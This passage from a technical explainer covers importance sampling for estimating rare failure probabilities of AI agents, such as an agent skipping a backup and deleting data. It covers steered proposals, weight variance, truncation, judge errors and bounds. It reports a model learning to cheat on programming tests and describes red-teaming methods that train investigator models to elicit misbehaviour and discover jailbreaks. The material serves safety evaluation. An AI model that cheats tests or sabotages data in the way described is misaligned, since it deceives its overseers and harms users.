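A well-aimed proposal does not remove the dispersion either. A standard method, used for Biondini's 85%-heads coin, centres the proposal on the most likely way for the event to happen. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) studied this method for systems driven by random noise of strength ε, in which events become rarer as ε shrinks. They proved that the relative standard deviation of the estimate still grows like ε^(−1/4), because the method ignores the shape of the event's boundary. That growth is slow, but their setting has smooth boundaries and known gradients, which a language model's failure event lacks.

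### The curse of horizon

Researchers in off-policy evaluation met this problem years earlier. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) warned in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) called the problem the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, and the name is still in use. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a lower bound on the variance that, under some extra assumptions, is also exponential in the horizon.

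*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) describes how individual weights behave in Markov processes, where the next step depends only on the current state. With probability one, the weight of a run of T steps shrinks like e^(−cT), where c is the average KL divergence per step of the proposal from the target, but the expected value of the weight is 1 for every T.

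Per-decision weights reduce the instability somewhat by leaving out every token after the one where the verdict becomes final. In the two-word example, if the agent deletes the database at token 50 of a 2,000-token run, the weight's second moment is 1.6 instead of 4 × 10⁸. Shortening the weight this way never increases the variance of a yes-or-no failure estimate, because the shorter weight is the average of the full weight over all possible continuations.

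The guarantee no longer holds when the tester adds up several rewards, for example to estimate how many harmful commands an agent issues per run. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill built a two-step example in which per-decision weights raised the variance from 0.12 to 0.24 because the terms of the sum were correlated. Per-decision weights also don't reduce the variance that comes from tokens before the failure. In general, the variance with these weights still grows exponentially with the length of the run unless late rewards shrink fast enough, which for an agent means late failures would have to be exponentially rarer than early ones.

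Marginal weights replace the product of ratios with a single ratio, which is how often the target reaches a given state and takes a given action there, divided by how often the proposal does. If many routes lead to the same state, the differences between the routes average out. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved that the variance can then grow only with the square of the horizon. In another of their small examples, however, marginal weights did worse than the full product even when the ratios were known exactly. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) applies marginal weights to agents.

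For a language model, though, the state is the whole text in its context, and two runs almost never produce the same text. Only one route then leads to each state, so the marginal weight is the full product again. A tester could use a summary as the state, such as which files exist and whether the agent made a backup, but the model's next action also depends on details that the summary omits. The tester would also have to estimate the ratios, and errors in those estimates would bias the result.

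### Why most estimates come out too low

In the two-word example with 2,000 tokens, a typical run of the proposal has a weight of about 1/20,000. The average weight is still 1, and about half of that average comes from runs with weights above 20,000. In those runs, the 55–45 choices happened to split about evenly, as they would under the target. Roughly four in every million runs of the proposal are like this.

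A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain none of them, and its average weight will usually be nearer 0.1 than 1. Very rarely, a test does contain one, and its average is far too high. The overshoots balance the shortfalls on average, so the estimate is still unbiased, but a company that runs one test will probably see a shortfall. The failure estimate has the same problem, slightly worse, because it averages the weights of only the runs that failed.

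This error is awkward for safety work because it usually makes the agent look safer than it is. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) points out that the logarithm of an unbiased, non-negative estimate is on average at or below the logarithm of the true value, and it uses such estimates as probable lower bounds.

### A lower bound from a single estimate

The tendency to fall short leads to a guarantee. An importance sampling estimate is never negative and its average is μ. If it came out at 20μ or more with a probability above 1/20, those cases alone would push the average above μ. So

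Pr(μ̂ ≥ 20μ) ≤ 1/20

By Markov's inequality, μ̂/20 is below μ with probability at least 95%. In the backup example, an estimate of 2.12 × 10⁻⁵ would let the tester state with 95% confidence that the agent's failure probability is above about 10⁻⁶.

Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*, applied this bound to probabilistic networks and stressed that it holds for any number of samples, even one. It holds even if the variance is infinite. It also holds if the proposal misses some failures, because the estimate's average is then below μ. The bound requires correct weights and an unchanged environment, and if the judge raises false alarms, it applies to the alarm rate rather than the failure rate.

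Dividing by 20 makes the bound looser than necessary when the weights are stable. Gogate and colleagues therefore combine several independent estimates. The smallest of k estimates, divided by α, is a lower bound with confidence 1 − 1/α^k. With five estimates, a divisor of about 1.8 gives 95% confidence, although the smallest of the five may itself be low.

A tester who tries ten steering strengths and reports the largest of the ten estimates cannot divide it by 20 to get a 95% confidence lower bound, because each estimate had its own chance of overshooting. If the ten estimates are independent, the right divisor is about 195. There is no matching upper bound, because an estimate can be low simply because the samples missed some way of failing.

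### What the observed weights can reveal

The first check is whether the weights of all runs, including the harmless ones, average about 1. If the weights are correct, Markov's inequality limits the probability of an average above 20 to at most 5%, so such an average suggests a mistake in the log-probabilities. An average far below 1 may mean that the proposal cannot produce some of the target's runs, or that the sample does not yet include the runs with large weights. An average close to 1 is reassuring about ordinary runs but is little evidence about failures. In the backup example, failures contribute 0.00002 of the total, so the average would barely change if every failure's weight were wrong by a factor of ten.

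Effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread across the runs:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all the weights are equal, and it approaches 1 when one run has nearly all the weight. To judge an estimate of μ, the tester should compute the ESS from the failures alone. The estimated relative variance of μ̂ is exactly 1/ESS − 1/N. With 200 equal-weight failures in 1,000 runs, that is 1/200 − 1/1,000 = 0.004, which gives a standard error of about 6% of the estimate. The ESS of all 1,000 runs is about 510 because the harmless runs have unequal weights, but those weights don't affect the estimate of μ.

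The name "effective sample size" is misleading for rare events. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) explains that the formula is used in place of a quantity that usually can't be computed, which is N times the variance of plain sampling from the target, divided by the mean squared error of the weighted estimate. This quantity is the number of naive runs that would be as accurate. In the backup example it is 12.5 million, but the formula can never give more than N. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) retraced the formula's derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* and found so many assumptions that they doubted it was even a reasonable approximation.

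A more serious problem is that ESS uses only the runs that occurred. In 500 sets of rolls with the 99.99% die, there is a 67% chance that every set is eight sixes. If that happens, all the weights are equal and the ESS is 500, the maximum, but the estimate is 41 times too low. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about their own use of ESS, and *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) gives it for methods that adjust their proposals as they go.

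The estimated standard error has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any tolerance there is a number of samples at which the estimated variance will very probably be below that tolerance, however different the proposal and the target are. They showed this by reweighting 100 flips of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a million samples and misrepresented the actual error.

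They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated tests, and trusting the estimate only when that average is below a threshold such as 1%. This check caught the problem in the coin example, but they also show that it can fail. In their counterexample, the proposal chooses evenly among a huge number of outcomes, one of which holds half the target's probability. Until that outcome is sampled, all the weights are equal and the largest share stays small, even though the average weight is only half what it should be. Failing any of these checks is therefore good evidence of a problem, but passing is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

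### Changing the weights to steady them

Self-normalised weights divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

μ̃ = (w₁F₁ + … + w_N F_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N)

Statisticians use the self-normalized estimator μ̃ when they know the target's probabilities only up to a constant factor. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels that factor, along with any error that multiplies every weight by the same amount. The estimator is biased, but the bias shrinks as N grows. With one run, μ̃ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't, so its average is the proposal's failure rate r. The bias can be extreme for a strongly steered model. If every run fails, as under the ideal proposal, μ̃ equals 1 whatever μ is. Estimating the denominator well takes many ordinary runs, and steering removes them. The Markov bound also doesn't apply to μ̃, because the average of μ̃ can be above μ.

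Weight clipping replaces any weight above a cap with the cap. This limits how much one run can change a failure estimate, but it always biases the estimate downward, by the amount of weight it cuts off. In the two-word example with 2,000 tokens, a cap of 100 keeps only about a sixth of the total weight. Because clipping can only lower the estimate's average, the clipped estimate divided by 20 is still a valid 95% lower bound.

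Reinforcement learning uses a different kind of clipping, which would be a mistake to copy here. The version Song and colleagues describe keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which steadies training but adds some bias. The lower bound is a problem here because a failure's weight should be tiny. In the backup example the weight is 10⁻⁴, and a floor of 0.8 (ε = 0.2) would raise the estimated failure probability from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.16.

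Length normalisation, which replaces the product of T ratios with its T-th root, does similar harm. *VESPO* describes a training method that does this and notes that it introduces bias. Over 2,000 tokens, a weight of 10⁻⁴ becomes 0.995. With weights this close to 1, the estimate is almost the proposal's raw failure rate.

### Scoring an estimator

To compare methods, researchers test them on events whose true probability they know and repeat each estimate many times. The usual score is the relative mean squared error, the average of (μ̂/μ − 1)². Yang and colleagues explain that this score is misleading for rare events because it penalizes large overestimates far more than underestimates. An underestimate has a squared relative error of at most 1, even if the estimate is zero, while an estimate of 10μ has an error of 81 and one of 100μ has an error of 9,801. A method that always returns zero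 therefore scores 1 and may beat a method that is usually close but occasionally far too high.

The score is also hard to measure, because a few rare overshoots can account for most of it. For the 99.99% die with 500 sets, the true relative mean squared error is about 2.4. Two thirds of repeats score 0.95, so a handful of repeats can easily make the method look better than it is.

Yang and colleagues use quantile log error instead. For each repeat they compute |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|, the number of powers of ten between the estimate and the true value, and they report the 95th percentile. A value of 1 means 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true value. An estimate of zero has infinite error, which suits safety testing because a false zero is the most dangerous answer there. The measure excludes the worst 5% of repeats and gives only a small penalty for steady bias. For example,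 a method that always returned half the true value would score 0.3. Computing the measure also requires the true μ, so testers cannot use it on a real agent whose failure probability is unknown.

By this measure, longer outputs did little harm in their experiments. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, their trained proposals needed about 349 runs to reach a quantile log error of 1 with outputs of 10 tokens, and about 1,100 runs with outputs of 50. But at 50 tokens, a divergence of 0.01 per token raises the second moment only to 1.6, and an agent's run may be a hundred times longer.

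## Actions the target would never take and failures the proposal never tries

Some runs are wasted if the steered model does things the target would never do, but the estimate is still right on average. If the steered model neglects something the target does, the estimate is usually too low, and the error may not be visible in the observed runs.

### Wasted runs

In the original backup example, the target skips the backup and deletes the data with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the proposal does so in 20% of runs. Suppose that in three quarters of those failures the proposal first writes a gloating message that the target would practically never write. Those runs have weights close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the estimate. The other failures make up 5% of runs, and each now has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.05 = 4 × 10⁻⁴. In 1,000 runs, about 50 failures contribute meaningfully to the estimate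 instead of 200. The estimate's average stays the same, but its relative standard error rises from 6% to 14%.

A steered model can behave outlandishly without undermining the method, as long as it also fails often enough in the ways the target would. But a model's probabilities add up to one, so steering it heavily toward strange failures can make ordinary ones less likely. Yang and colleagues warn that a proposal may learn to fail through text that is highly unnatural for the target, and so neglect the paths the target would take. They call this under-coverage, meaning that the proposal gives a failure trajectory too little probability relative to the target.

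The same asymmetry applies to the signal that guides the steering. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then runs a destructive delete command. A signal that rewards every delete command also rewards attempts without the permissions, which wastes runs. A signal that fails to reward some of the real failures is more harmful, because the proposal may then almost never produce them.

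### A neglected way to fail

In the section on the ideal proposal, the backup agent could also fail by making the backup and then wiping both copies. Suppose the target does this with probability 10⁻⁵, so that μ is 3 × 10⁻⁵ in total. The proposal, which the tester steered toward skipping backups, wipes both copies with probability 10⁻⁶.

A test of 1,000 steered runs has a 99.9% chance of containing no double wipe. If it contains none, the estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is a third too low, yet every check from the previous section looks normal. The failures' effective sample size is still about 200, the calculated standard error is 6%, and the weights of all runs average about 1. The largest failure weight is 0.5% of the total.

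The estimator is still unbiased. About one test in a thousand includes a double wipe, whose weight of 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁶ = 10 pushes the estimate to about 0.01, more than 300 times the true value. Steering raised the overall failure rate by a factor of nearly 7,000 but made the estimate worse. Its true relative standard error is about 1,050%, compared with 580% for 1,000 naive runs.

Adding more steered runs is a poor remedy, because a 95% chance of seeing a double wipe takes about 3 million runs of the proposal but only 300,000 runs of the target. Training the proposal further could make the missed failures even harder to find. Yang and colleagues note that each update can favour the failures already found and lower the probability of the others.

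*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) describes an earlier case of this problem, in a simulation of an electric utility that burns oil when its other sources run short. The utility could exhaust its oil through one extreme month or several moderately bad ones. The standard technique skews every month toward high demand at once, so it under-samples winters in which a single month exhausts the oil. The weights of those winters have no upper limit, and Hesterberg warned that the problem "may be impossible to diagnose" because the sample might not include any of them.

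Hesterberg used a separate altered distribution for each combination of months, seven in all for a three-month winter, and mixed them with the original distribution. For estimating the probability of a shortage, this was about 55 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo, while a mixture with only one altered distribution was about 12 times as efficient. A tester could likewise steer one model toward skipped backups, another toward double wipes, and so on, but this only works for failures that someone has thought of. A proposal can also miss failures when the definition of failure is broadened. Liu and colleagues prove that even the ideal proposal for one definition gives no probability to the failures that a broader one adds.

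Liu and colleagues also tested a rival method, the activation-steering estimator of Angell and colleagues, on a small story-writing model. The event was a toxic story, which had a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. On average, 45% of the steered samples were toxic, but this high hit rate didn't make the estimates accurate. Across repeated tests of 14,336 samples each, they had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, about three times the true probability. Naive Monte Carlo with the same number of samples would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. About 11% of the steered estimates were zero. The results don't show how much of the error came from missing some kinds of toxic story and how much came from uneven weights within the kinds that were found.

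Methods that search for rare inputs can also underestimate the probability of failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that, for the rarest target tokens, importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. It proposes a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When the penalty for underestimates is heavy, a method that tends to overestimate can rank above a less biased one, which may be appropriate for an audit of catastrophic failures.

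### Zeros from truncated sampling

The neglected probabilities have been small so far, but sampling settings can make them exactly zero. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the common rules. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. Min-p sampling keeps every token that is at least a fixed fraction as likely as the top one. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

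If the target uses one of these rules, a single token outside its allowed set gives the whole run a weight of zero. Suppose 0.5% of the proposal's tokens fall outside. After 1,000 tokens, the share of runs that still have a positive weight is

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Of 1,000 runs of the backup agent, about seven remain usable, and on average 1.3 of those are failures. The estimate is still unbiased because each usable run has a weight about 150 times larger than before, but about one in four tests of 1,000 runs will contain no usable failures.

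The tester can fix this by applying the target's truncation to the proposal. At each step, the tester computes the target's allowed set of tokens, removes all other tokens from the proposal's distribution and rescales what is left. The proposal then never loses a run by sampling a token the target forbids. The allowed set must come from the target with its own prompt, so the target has to run alongside the proposal during generation instead of just scoring the finished transcript. The weights are exact if the tester uses the rescaled probabilities for both models.

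Forgetting to rescale the target's probabilities after truncation can make importance weights far too small. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for a token that survives top-k truncation, the full probability divided by the rescaled probability equals the total probability of the surviving set. If that set holds 98% of the probability at a typical step, using the full probabilities for the target makes the weight of a 1,000-token run about 600 million times too small.

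Truncation can also change μ. If skipping the backup depended on one token with probability 0.01, a target with top-p set to 0.95 would never skip it, because the alternative has 99% of the probability. A tester who computes the weights from an untruncated target measures a different system from the one in use. Greedy decoding (top-k with k = 1) is the extreme case and makes steering the outputs useless.

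The opposite mistake is to truncate the proposal when the target is untruncated. The proposal then can't produce some of the target's runs, and weighting can't restore them. If 0.5% of the target's tokens fall outside the proposal's allowed sets, the proposal can produce only 0.7% of the target's 1,000-token runs. If failures are excluded at the same rate as other runs, the estimate is on average about 150 times too low. The average weight would also be near 0.007 instead of 1, which should alert the tester, unless the truncation removed only failures.

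Reinforcement-learning researchers make this second mistake when they generate training text with truncated sampling and then compute ratios with an untruncated model. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two solutions. The first is to save the truncation sets and apply them to the other model. The second is to switch truncation off during generation, as the paper does in its experiments. Only the second solution suits a failure estimate with an untruncated target, because applying the proposal's sets to the target would change the probability being measured.

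### Mixing in the target

A proposal that sometimes runs the target itself can produce everything the target can. In a per-trajectory mixture, the tester runs the unmodified target with probability α and the steered model otherwise, and keeps the same model for the whole run. The probability of a trajectory is then αP(τ) + (1 − α)Q(τ), so its weight is

w_α(τ) = P(τ) / [αP(τ) + (1 − α)Q(τ)] = 1 / [α + (1 − α)/w(τ)]

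where w(τ) is the ordinary weight P(τ)/Q(τ). The environment's probabilities still cancel, because w_α depends only on w. The tester uses this formula for every run, whichever model produced it, and so must score the target's runs with the steered model too.

However small Q(τ) is, w_α cannot exceed 1/α. This also limits the variance:

E[w_α²F] ≤ (1/α) × E[w_αF] = μ/α, so Var(μ̂) ≤ μ/(αN)

Naive Monte Carlo has a variance of about μ/N, so the mixture's variance is at most about 1/α times as large. Hesterberg called this a "defensive mixture" and proposed it in response to a 1983 textbook that had judged importance sampling in many dimensions to be risky. He generally set α between 0.1 and 0.5, and advised running exactly αN simulations from the target instead of letting that number vary randomly.

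This protection is valuable for long agent runs. In the previous section's two-word example, the variance grew exponentially with the length of the run. With α = 0.1, it would be at most about ten times that of naive Monte Carlo.

The mixture helps much less with finding a failure that the steered model rarely produces. The next table gives the true relative standard errors for 1,000 runs of the backup agent with two ways to fail. In the last two rows, the steered model produces double wipes far less often.

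| Source of the runs | Steered model's probability of a double wipe | Weight of a double wipe | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | – | 1 | 580% |
| Steered model only | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 1,050% |
| Mixture, α = 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 | 760% |
| Steered model only | 10⁻¹² | 10,000,000 | about 1,000,000% |
| Mixture, α = 0.1 | 10⁻¹² | 10 | 1,050% |

The mixture prevents the severe failure in the fourth row, but the typical estimate is still a third too low. None of these tests is likely to contain a double wipe. Even the mixture in the third row has only a 0.2% chance of producing a double wipe in 1,000 runs.

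Mixing can increase the variance of the estimate when the steered model was already good. The guarantee compares the mixture only with naive Monte Carlo, and He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, point out that a defensive mixture may be much more variable than its best component. They describe a reply to Hesterberg, published by Owen and Zhou in 2000, that uses control variates, which are quantities whose true average is known. When runs are sampled from the mixture, each component's probability of a run divided by the mixture's probability averages exactly 1. If the sample average differs from 1, a regression shows how to adjust the estimate.

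With the best adjustment, the variance is no larger than if the tester had kept only the best component's share of the runs and discarded the rest. He and Owen's proof assumes that the target can produce everything the steered models can. A truncated target violates that assumption unless the tester masks the proposals as well. The adjustment may help little with rare events. In Hesterberg's oil simulation, a related regression improved the efficiency for the shortage probability only from 55 to 58 times that of naive Monte Carlo. The adjustment also would not reveal the double wipe, because no component of the backup agent's mixture produces it often.

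### Mixing at every token

Angell and colleagues mix in the target differently. At each token they average the two models' probabilities:

q_mix(y | s) = (1 − α) × q(y | s) + α × p(y | s)

Some papers that mix the target into the proposal at each token cite Hesterberg's and Owen and Zhou's work, but per-token mixing gives a much weaker guarantee than mixing whole trajectories. If α is the target's share of the mixture, each token's ratio is at most 1/α, so the weight of a run with T tokens can be as large as α⁻ᵀ under this bound. With α = 0.5 and 1,000 tokens, that limit is about 10³⁰¹. Per-token mixing ensures that the proposal can produce everything the target can, but not that it will do so at a useful rate. If a failure depends on 20 particular tokens that the steered model almost never writes, a half-and-half mixture at each token may make those tokens about a million times less likely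 than they are under the target. A half-and-half mixture of whole trajectories makes the failure at least half as likely as under the target.

Per-token mixing reduces the noise from incidental wording. In the two-word example, averaging 55–45 with 50–50 gives 52.5–47.5, which cuts the divergence at each token to a quarter. After 2,000 tokens, the second moment of the weight is about 150 instead of 4 × 10⁸. But mixing also weakens steering at the decisions that lead to failure. The backup agent would skip the backup with probability 0.255 instead of 0.5 and then delete the data with probability 0.201 instead of 0.4, so its failure rate would fall from 20% to about 5%.

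A tester can combine the two kinds of mixing by using the per-token mixture as the steered model and running the pure target in a tenth of the trajectories. The weights are then steadier in ordinary runs, and no weight can exceed ten.

### What a clean steered test proves

A tester who runs a strongly steered agent many times and sees no failures learns no more about the target than they would from the same number of ordinary runs with no failures, unless they assume something about where the failures lie. This is true even though the steered agent was under pressure to fail.

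For a per-trajectory mixture, the calculation is short. All the failures might be things the steered model never does. Each run then fails with probability αμ, and N runs are all clean with probability (1 − αμ)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives

μ ≤ 3/(αN), approximately

With α = 0.1 and 10,000 clean runs, the upper limit is 3 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit from 10,000 clean runs of the target alone.

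No proposal can guarantee a better limit than about 3/N for every possible set of failures. To see why, suppose we rank all trajectories by the ratio of the proposal's probability to the target's, then collect them from the lowest ratio up until their total probability under the target is μ. (The total can come very close to μ because there are so many long texts and each is so unlikely.) Under the target, the ratio averages at most 1 over all trajectories, because the proposal's probabilities add up to one. Its average over the lowest-ranked trajectories can't be higher, so the proposal's probability of producing one of them is at most μ. If these trajectories are the failures, N runs of the proposal are at least as likely to contain no failures as N runs of the target, so finding none can't justify a better limit than it would under the target.

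Zhou (2025), in *From Minimax Optimal Importance Sampling to Uniformly Ergodic Importance-tempered MCMC*, proved a related result for self-normalised weights. The proposal with the smallest worst-case variance is the target itself, unless a single outcome has more than half of the target's probability. Steering helps only if it is based on a roughly correct guess about where the failures are.

A tester can do better by assuming that the proposal is at least c times as likely as the target to fail, whatever the failures are. N clean runs of the proposal then give an upper limit on μ of about 3/(cN). With c = 100, a thousand clean runs would give a limit of about 3 in 100,000. Justifying c is hard because observed failures show how strongly steering amplifies the kinds of failure that occurred but give little evidence about other kinds.

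The limit also applies when some failures do appear. Suppose a tester runs the backup agent 1,000 times, a tenth of them with the pure target, and gets an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. By the Markov bound of the previous section, μ is above 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. Without further assumptions, an upper limit can't be much below 3/(0.1 × 1,000), or 3%. So importance sampling can give good evidence that a risk exists while barely limiting how large it could be.

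Angell and colleagues used at most 1,000 samples per question to estimate very small probabilities of a harmful answer. For a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Neither estimate is an upper limit, because the original model could be many orders of magnitude more likely than estimated to give a kind of harmful answer that the steered model rarely gives.

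### Errors by the judge

The weights correct for the difference between the two models, but not for the judge's mistakes. What the tester estimates is the probability that the judge would call a run of the target a failure. If the judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless runs, that probability is

sμ + f(1 − μ)

In the original backup example, μ is 2 × 10⁻⁵. A judge that catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 gives a judged failure rate of about 10⁻³, which is 51 times the true rate.

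The same judge looks excellent on the steered runs, where it flags about 200 real failures and, on average, less than one harmless run in a sample of 1,000. But a harmless run in which the agent made the backup has a weight of 1.98, while a real failure has a weight of 10⁻⁴. One false alarm on such a harmless run adds about 0.002 to the estimate, a hundred times the true failure probability. False alarms on the target's ordinary behaviour therefore distort the estimate far more than those on the proposal's strange behaviour, because runs with strange behaviour have tiny weights.

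To keep this error below a tenth of μ, the false-alarm rate would have to be under 2 in a million. By the rule of three, confirming that directly would take about 1.5 million harmless runs without a false alarm, which brings back the original problem of needing too many runs to measure a rare event. Having a person check the roughly 200 flagged runs takes less work, and the other runs contribute nothing to the estimate. The few flagged runs with large weights should be checked first. The tester should fix the rules for review in advance, because overturning verdicts only when the estimate looks too high would bias it downward.

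Checking the runs that the judge flagged does not recover the failures it missed. If the judge misses half of the target's failures, the estimate is half what it should be. Measuring the miss rate on steered runs can mislead, because a steered model may fail more crudely than the target and be easier to catch. The tester should at least weight each real failure by its importance weight when calculating the miss rate. Angell and colleagues caution that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could behave harmfully without the judge detecting it.

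Yang and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by choosing events that a program can check, such as whether a particular word appears in the output. They could then verify probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For the backup agent, a script that checks whether the data still exist would be nearly as reliable, though it would also need to recognise when the user had asked for the deletion.

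## Proposals made with prompts and activation steering

The quickest way to make a proposal is to change the target model's prompt or activations while leaving its parameters unchanged. Both methods preserve much of the target's typical wording, so the importance weights vary less than they would with an unrelated model. Results so far are mixed, partly because a model induced to fail may fail differently from one that fails without intervention.

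### Changing the prompt

Let c be the target's prompt and c′ an altered one. The tester generates the run under c′, then passes the finished text through the same model with c in place of c′. The weight is the usual product of token ratios, each token's probability under c divided by its probability under c′.

An altered prompt can leave out a warning that the target's prompt contains, describe a tight deadline, give the model a careless persona, or show it transcripts of other agents failing. It can also directly instruct the model to commit the failure. A direct instruction probably raises the failure rate most, but the model may then talk about the instruction.

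Suppose the tester tells the backup agent to skip backups, and in 90% of runs the agent says it is doing so as instructed. The target has no such instruction, so those runs are wasted, like the ones with the gloating message in the previous section, and the relative standard error after 1,000 runs rises from 6% to 22%. If the agent makes the remark in 99.9% of runs, there is an 82% chance that every failure in a test of 1,000 runs includes it, in which case the estimate is practically zero. This second case is plausible because models that reason at length before acting often restate their instructions.

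It is better to prevent the remark, for instance by asking the model in c′ not to mention its instructions. This request needs no special correction, because it is part of the prompt under which the tester computes the denominator. Cleaning up the transcripts afterwards doesn't help. If the tester deletes the remark, the proposal's probability of the remaining text is a sum over every remark that could have stood there, which nobody can compute. Discarding the runs that contain the remark does little harm only if those runs still count in N. If 90% of runs contain it, dividing by the number of remaining runs would make the estimate ten times too high.

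A prompted proposal can also miss the target's failures even when its output doesn't mention the prompt. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had this problem when it tried to detect cheating on programming tests while a model was still learning to cheat. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a short passage that leaned toward a cheat and let the model write the rest, so the importance weight only had to account for the passage. Some passages came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was prompted to write plausible reasoning that led to the cheat. Others came from a copy of the tested model trained on cheating solutions.

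| Source and length of the passage | Average log-probability under the tested model | Runs that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Claude, 5 words | −28.8 | 0.5% |
| Trained copy, 5 words | −15.8 | 4.1% |
| Prompted Claude, 100 words | −327.9 | 0.9% |
| Trained copy, 100 words | −145.9 | 18.6% |

A gap of 13 in log-probability means that a typical five-word opening from Claude was about 440,000 times less likely under the tested model than one from the trained copy. Claude's passages also led to less cheating.

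Even the trained copy's passages gave estimates that were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint the estimate was 3.0 × 10⁻⁹, while plain sampling gave 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The plain figure was based on only a couple of successful cheats, but that uncertainty can't explain a factor of 100,000. EleutherAI found a likely explanation in the reasoning that preceded the target's own cheats. At a slightly later checkpoint, 35 of 56 cheats followed reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". In those cases the model wasn't trying to cheat but happened to write code that beat the test. Because the proposal generated deliberate cheats, it undersampled accidental ones.

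Later in training, when the target had begun to cheat on purpose, the estimates were within a factor of about six of the figures from plain sampling, and some were too high. One estimate was 1.4, which is impossible for a probability, but an unbiased estimator can exceed 1 when a few weights are large.

This is a serious problem for a tester who wants to know how often an agent will delete a database. If the deployed agent would delete it by confusing two directories, a proposal prompted to commit sabotage will give a poor estimate, even if it deletes the data often. A prompt that makes the directory names easier to confuse would probably work better, but the tester would have to think of that mistake first.

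### The propensity bound

When the weights are too uneven to average, their logarithms may still be steady enough. Recall that r is the proposal's failure rate and that μ equals r times the average weight of a failure. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log μ = log r + log E[w | failure] ≥ log r + E[log w | failure]

The two sides differ by KL(Q_F‖Q*), the divergence of the proposal's failures from the target's. This divergence penalises failures that the target would rarely produce, whereas the one in the earlier sample-size formula runs in the opposite direction and penalises failures that the proposal undersamples. The bound can therefore stay close to the true value even when the proposal undersamples one type of failure. In the example of the backup agent with two ways to fail, the proposal almost never wipes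 both copies, but the bound still gives μ ≥ 2 × 10⁻⁵, not far below the true 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Incidental wording loosens the Jensen bound much more. Adding 2,000 of the 55–45 word choices lowers the average log-weight by 10, which reduces the bound by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly 10⁻⁹. The bound's sampling error is small, since 200 failures determine the average log-weight to within about 0.3. But the Markov bound from the earlier section, which divides the ordinary estimate by 20, would usually be near 10⁻⁷ in this example. The Markov bound is therefore a better choice than the Jensen bound for a tester who only wants a lower limit on one agent's failure probability.

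In 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used this kind of bound for a different purpose: training "investigator" models by reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts that make a target model misbehave. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that almost no prompts earn a reward because the behaviour is so rare, so the investigator has nothing to learn from. Transluce therefore samples answers from a separate proposal model that misbehaves more readily, and rewards a prompt for making those answers more likely under the target. It calls the resulting quantity the propensity bound, or PRBO.

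Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the formula. For a prompt x and an answer y sampled from the proposal q, the reward is

λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

S is a judge's score, which they shifted to run from −100 to 0, and λ sets its influence. The same argument as above shows what this reward bounds. By importance sampling, the target's average of e^{λS} equals the proposal's average of e^{λS} × p/q. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives

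log E_p[e^{λS}] ≥ E_q[λS + log p − log q]

If S were 0 for a failure and minus infinity for anything else, e^{λS} would equal the yes-or-no verdict F and the left side would be log μ. With a graded score, near misses also count a little. At λ = 1.1, which worked best for Burzyński and colleagues, an answer ten points short of the top counts about 1/60,000 as much as a perfect one. This weight is negligible for many purposes, but it could matter if μ were 10⁻⁹ and near misses were common. The number is then a lower bound on a softened version of the failure probability, which can be larger than μ.

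Once the investigator finds effective prompts, the target's own answers also become informative. A later version of the reward therefore samples one answer from each model, takes the larger of the two rewards and subtracts log 2. For the target's own answer, p and q are the same, so its reward is λS. Call the two rewards A and B. The average of e^A and e^B still has the right expected value, and it is at least half of the larger one, so its logarithm is at least max(A, B) − log 2. By Jensen's inequality, the new reward is therefore, on average, at most the logarithm of that expected value.

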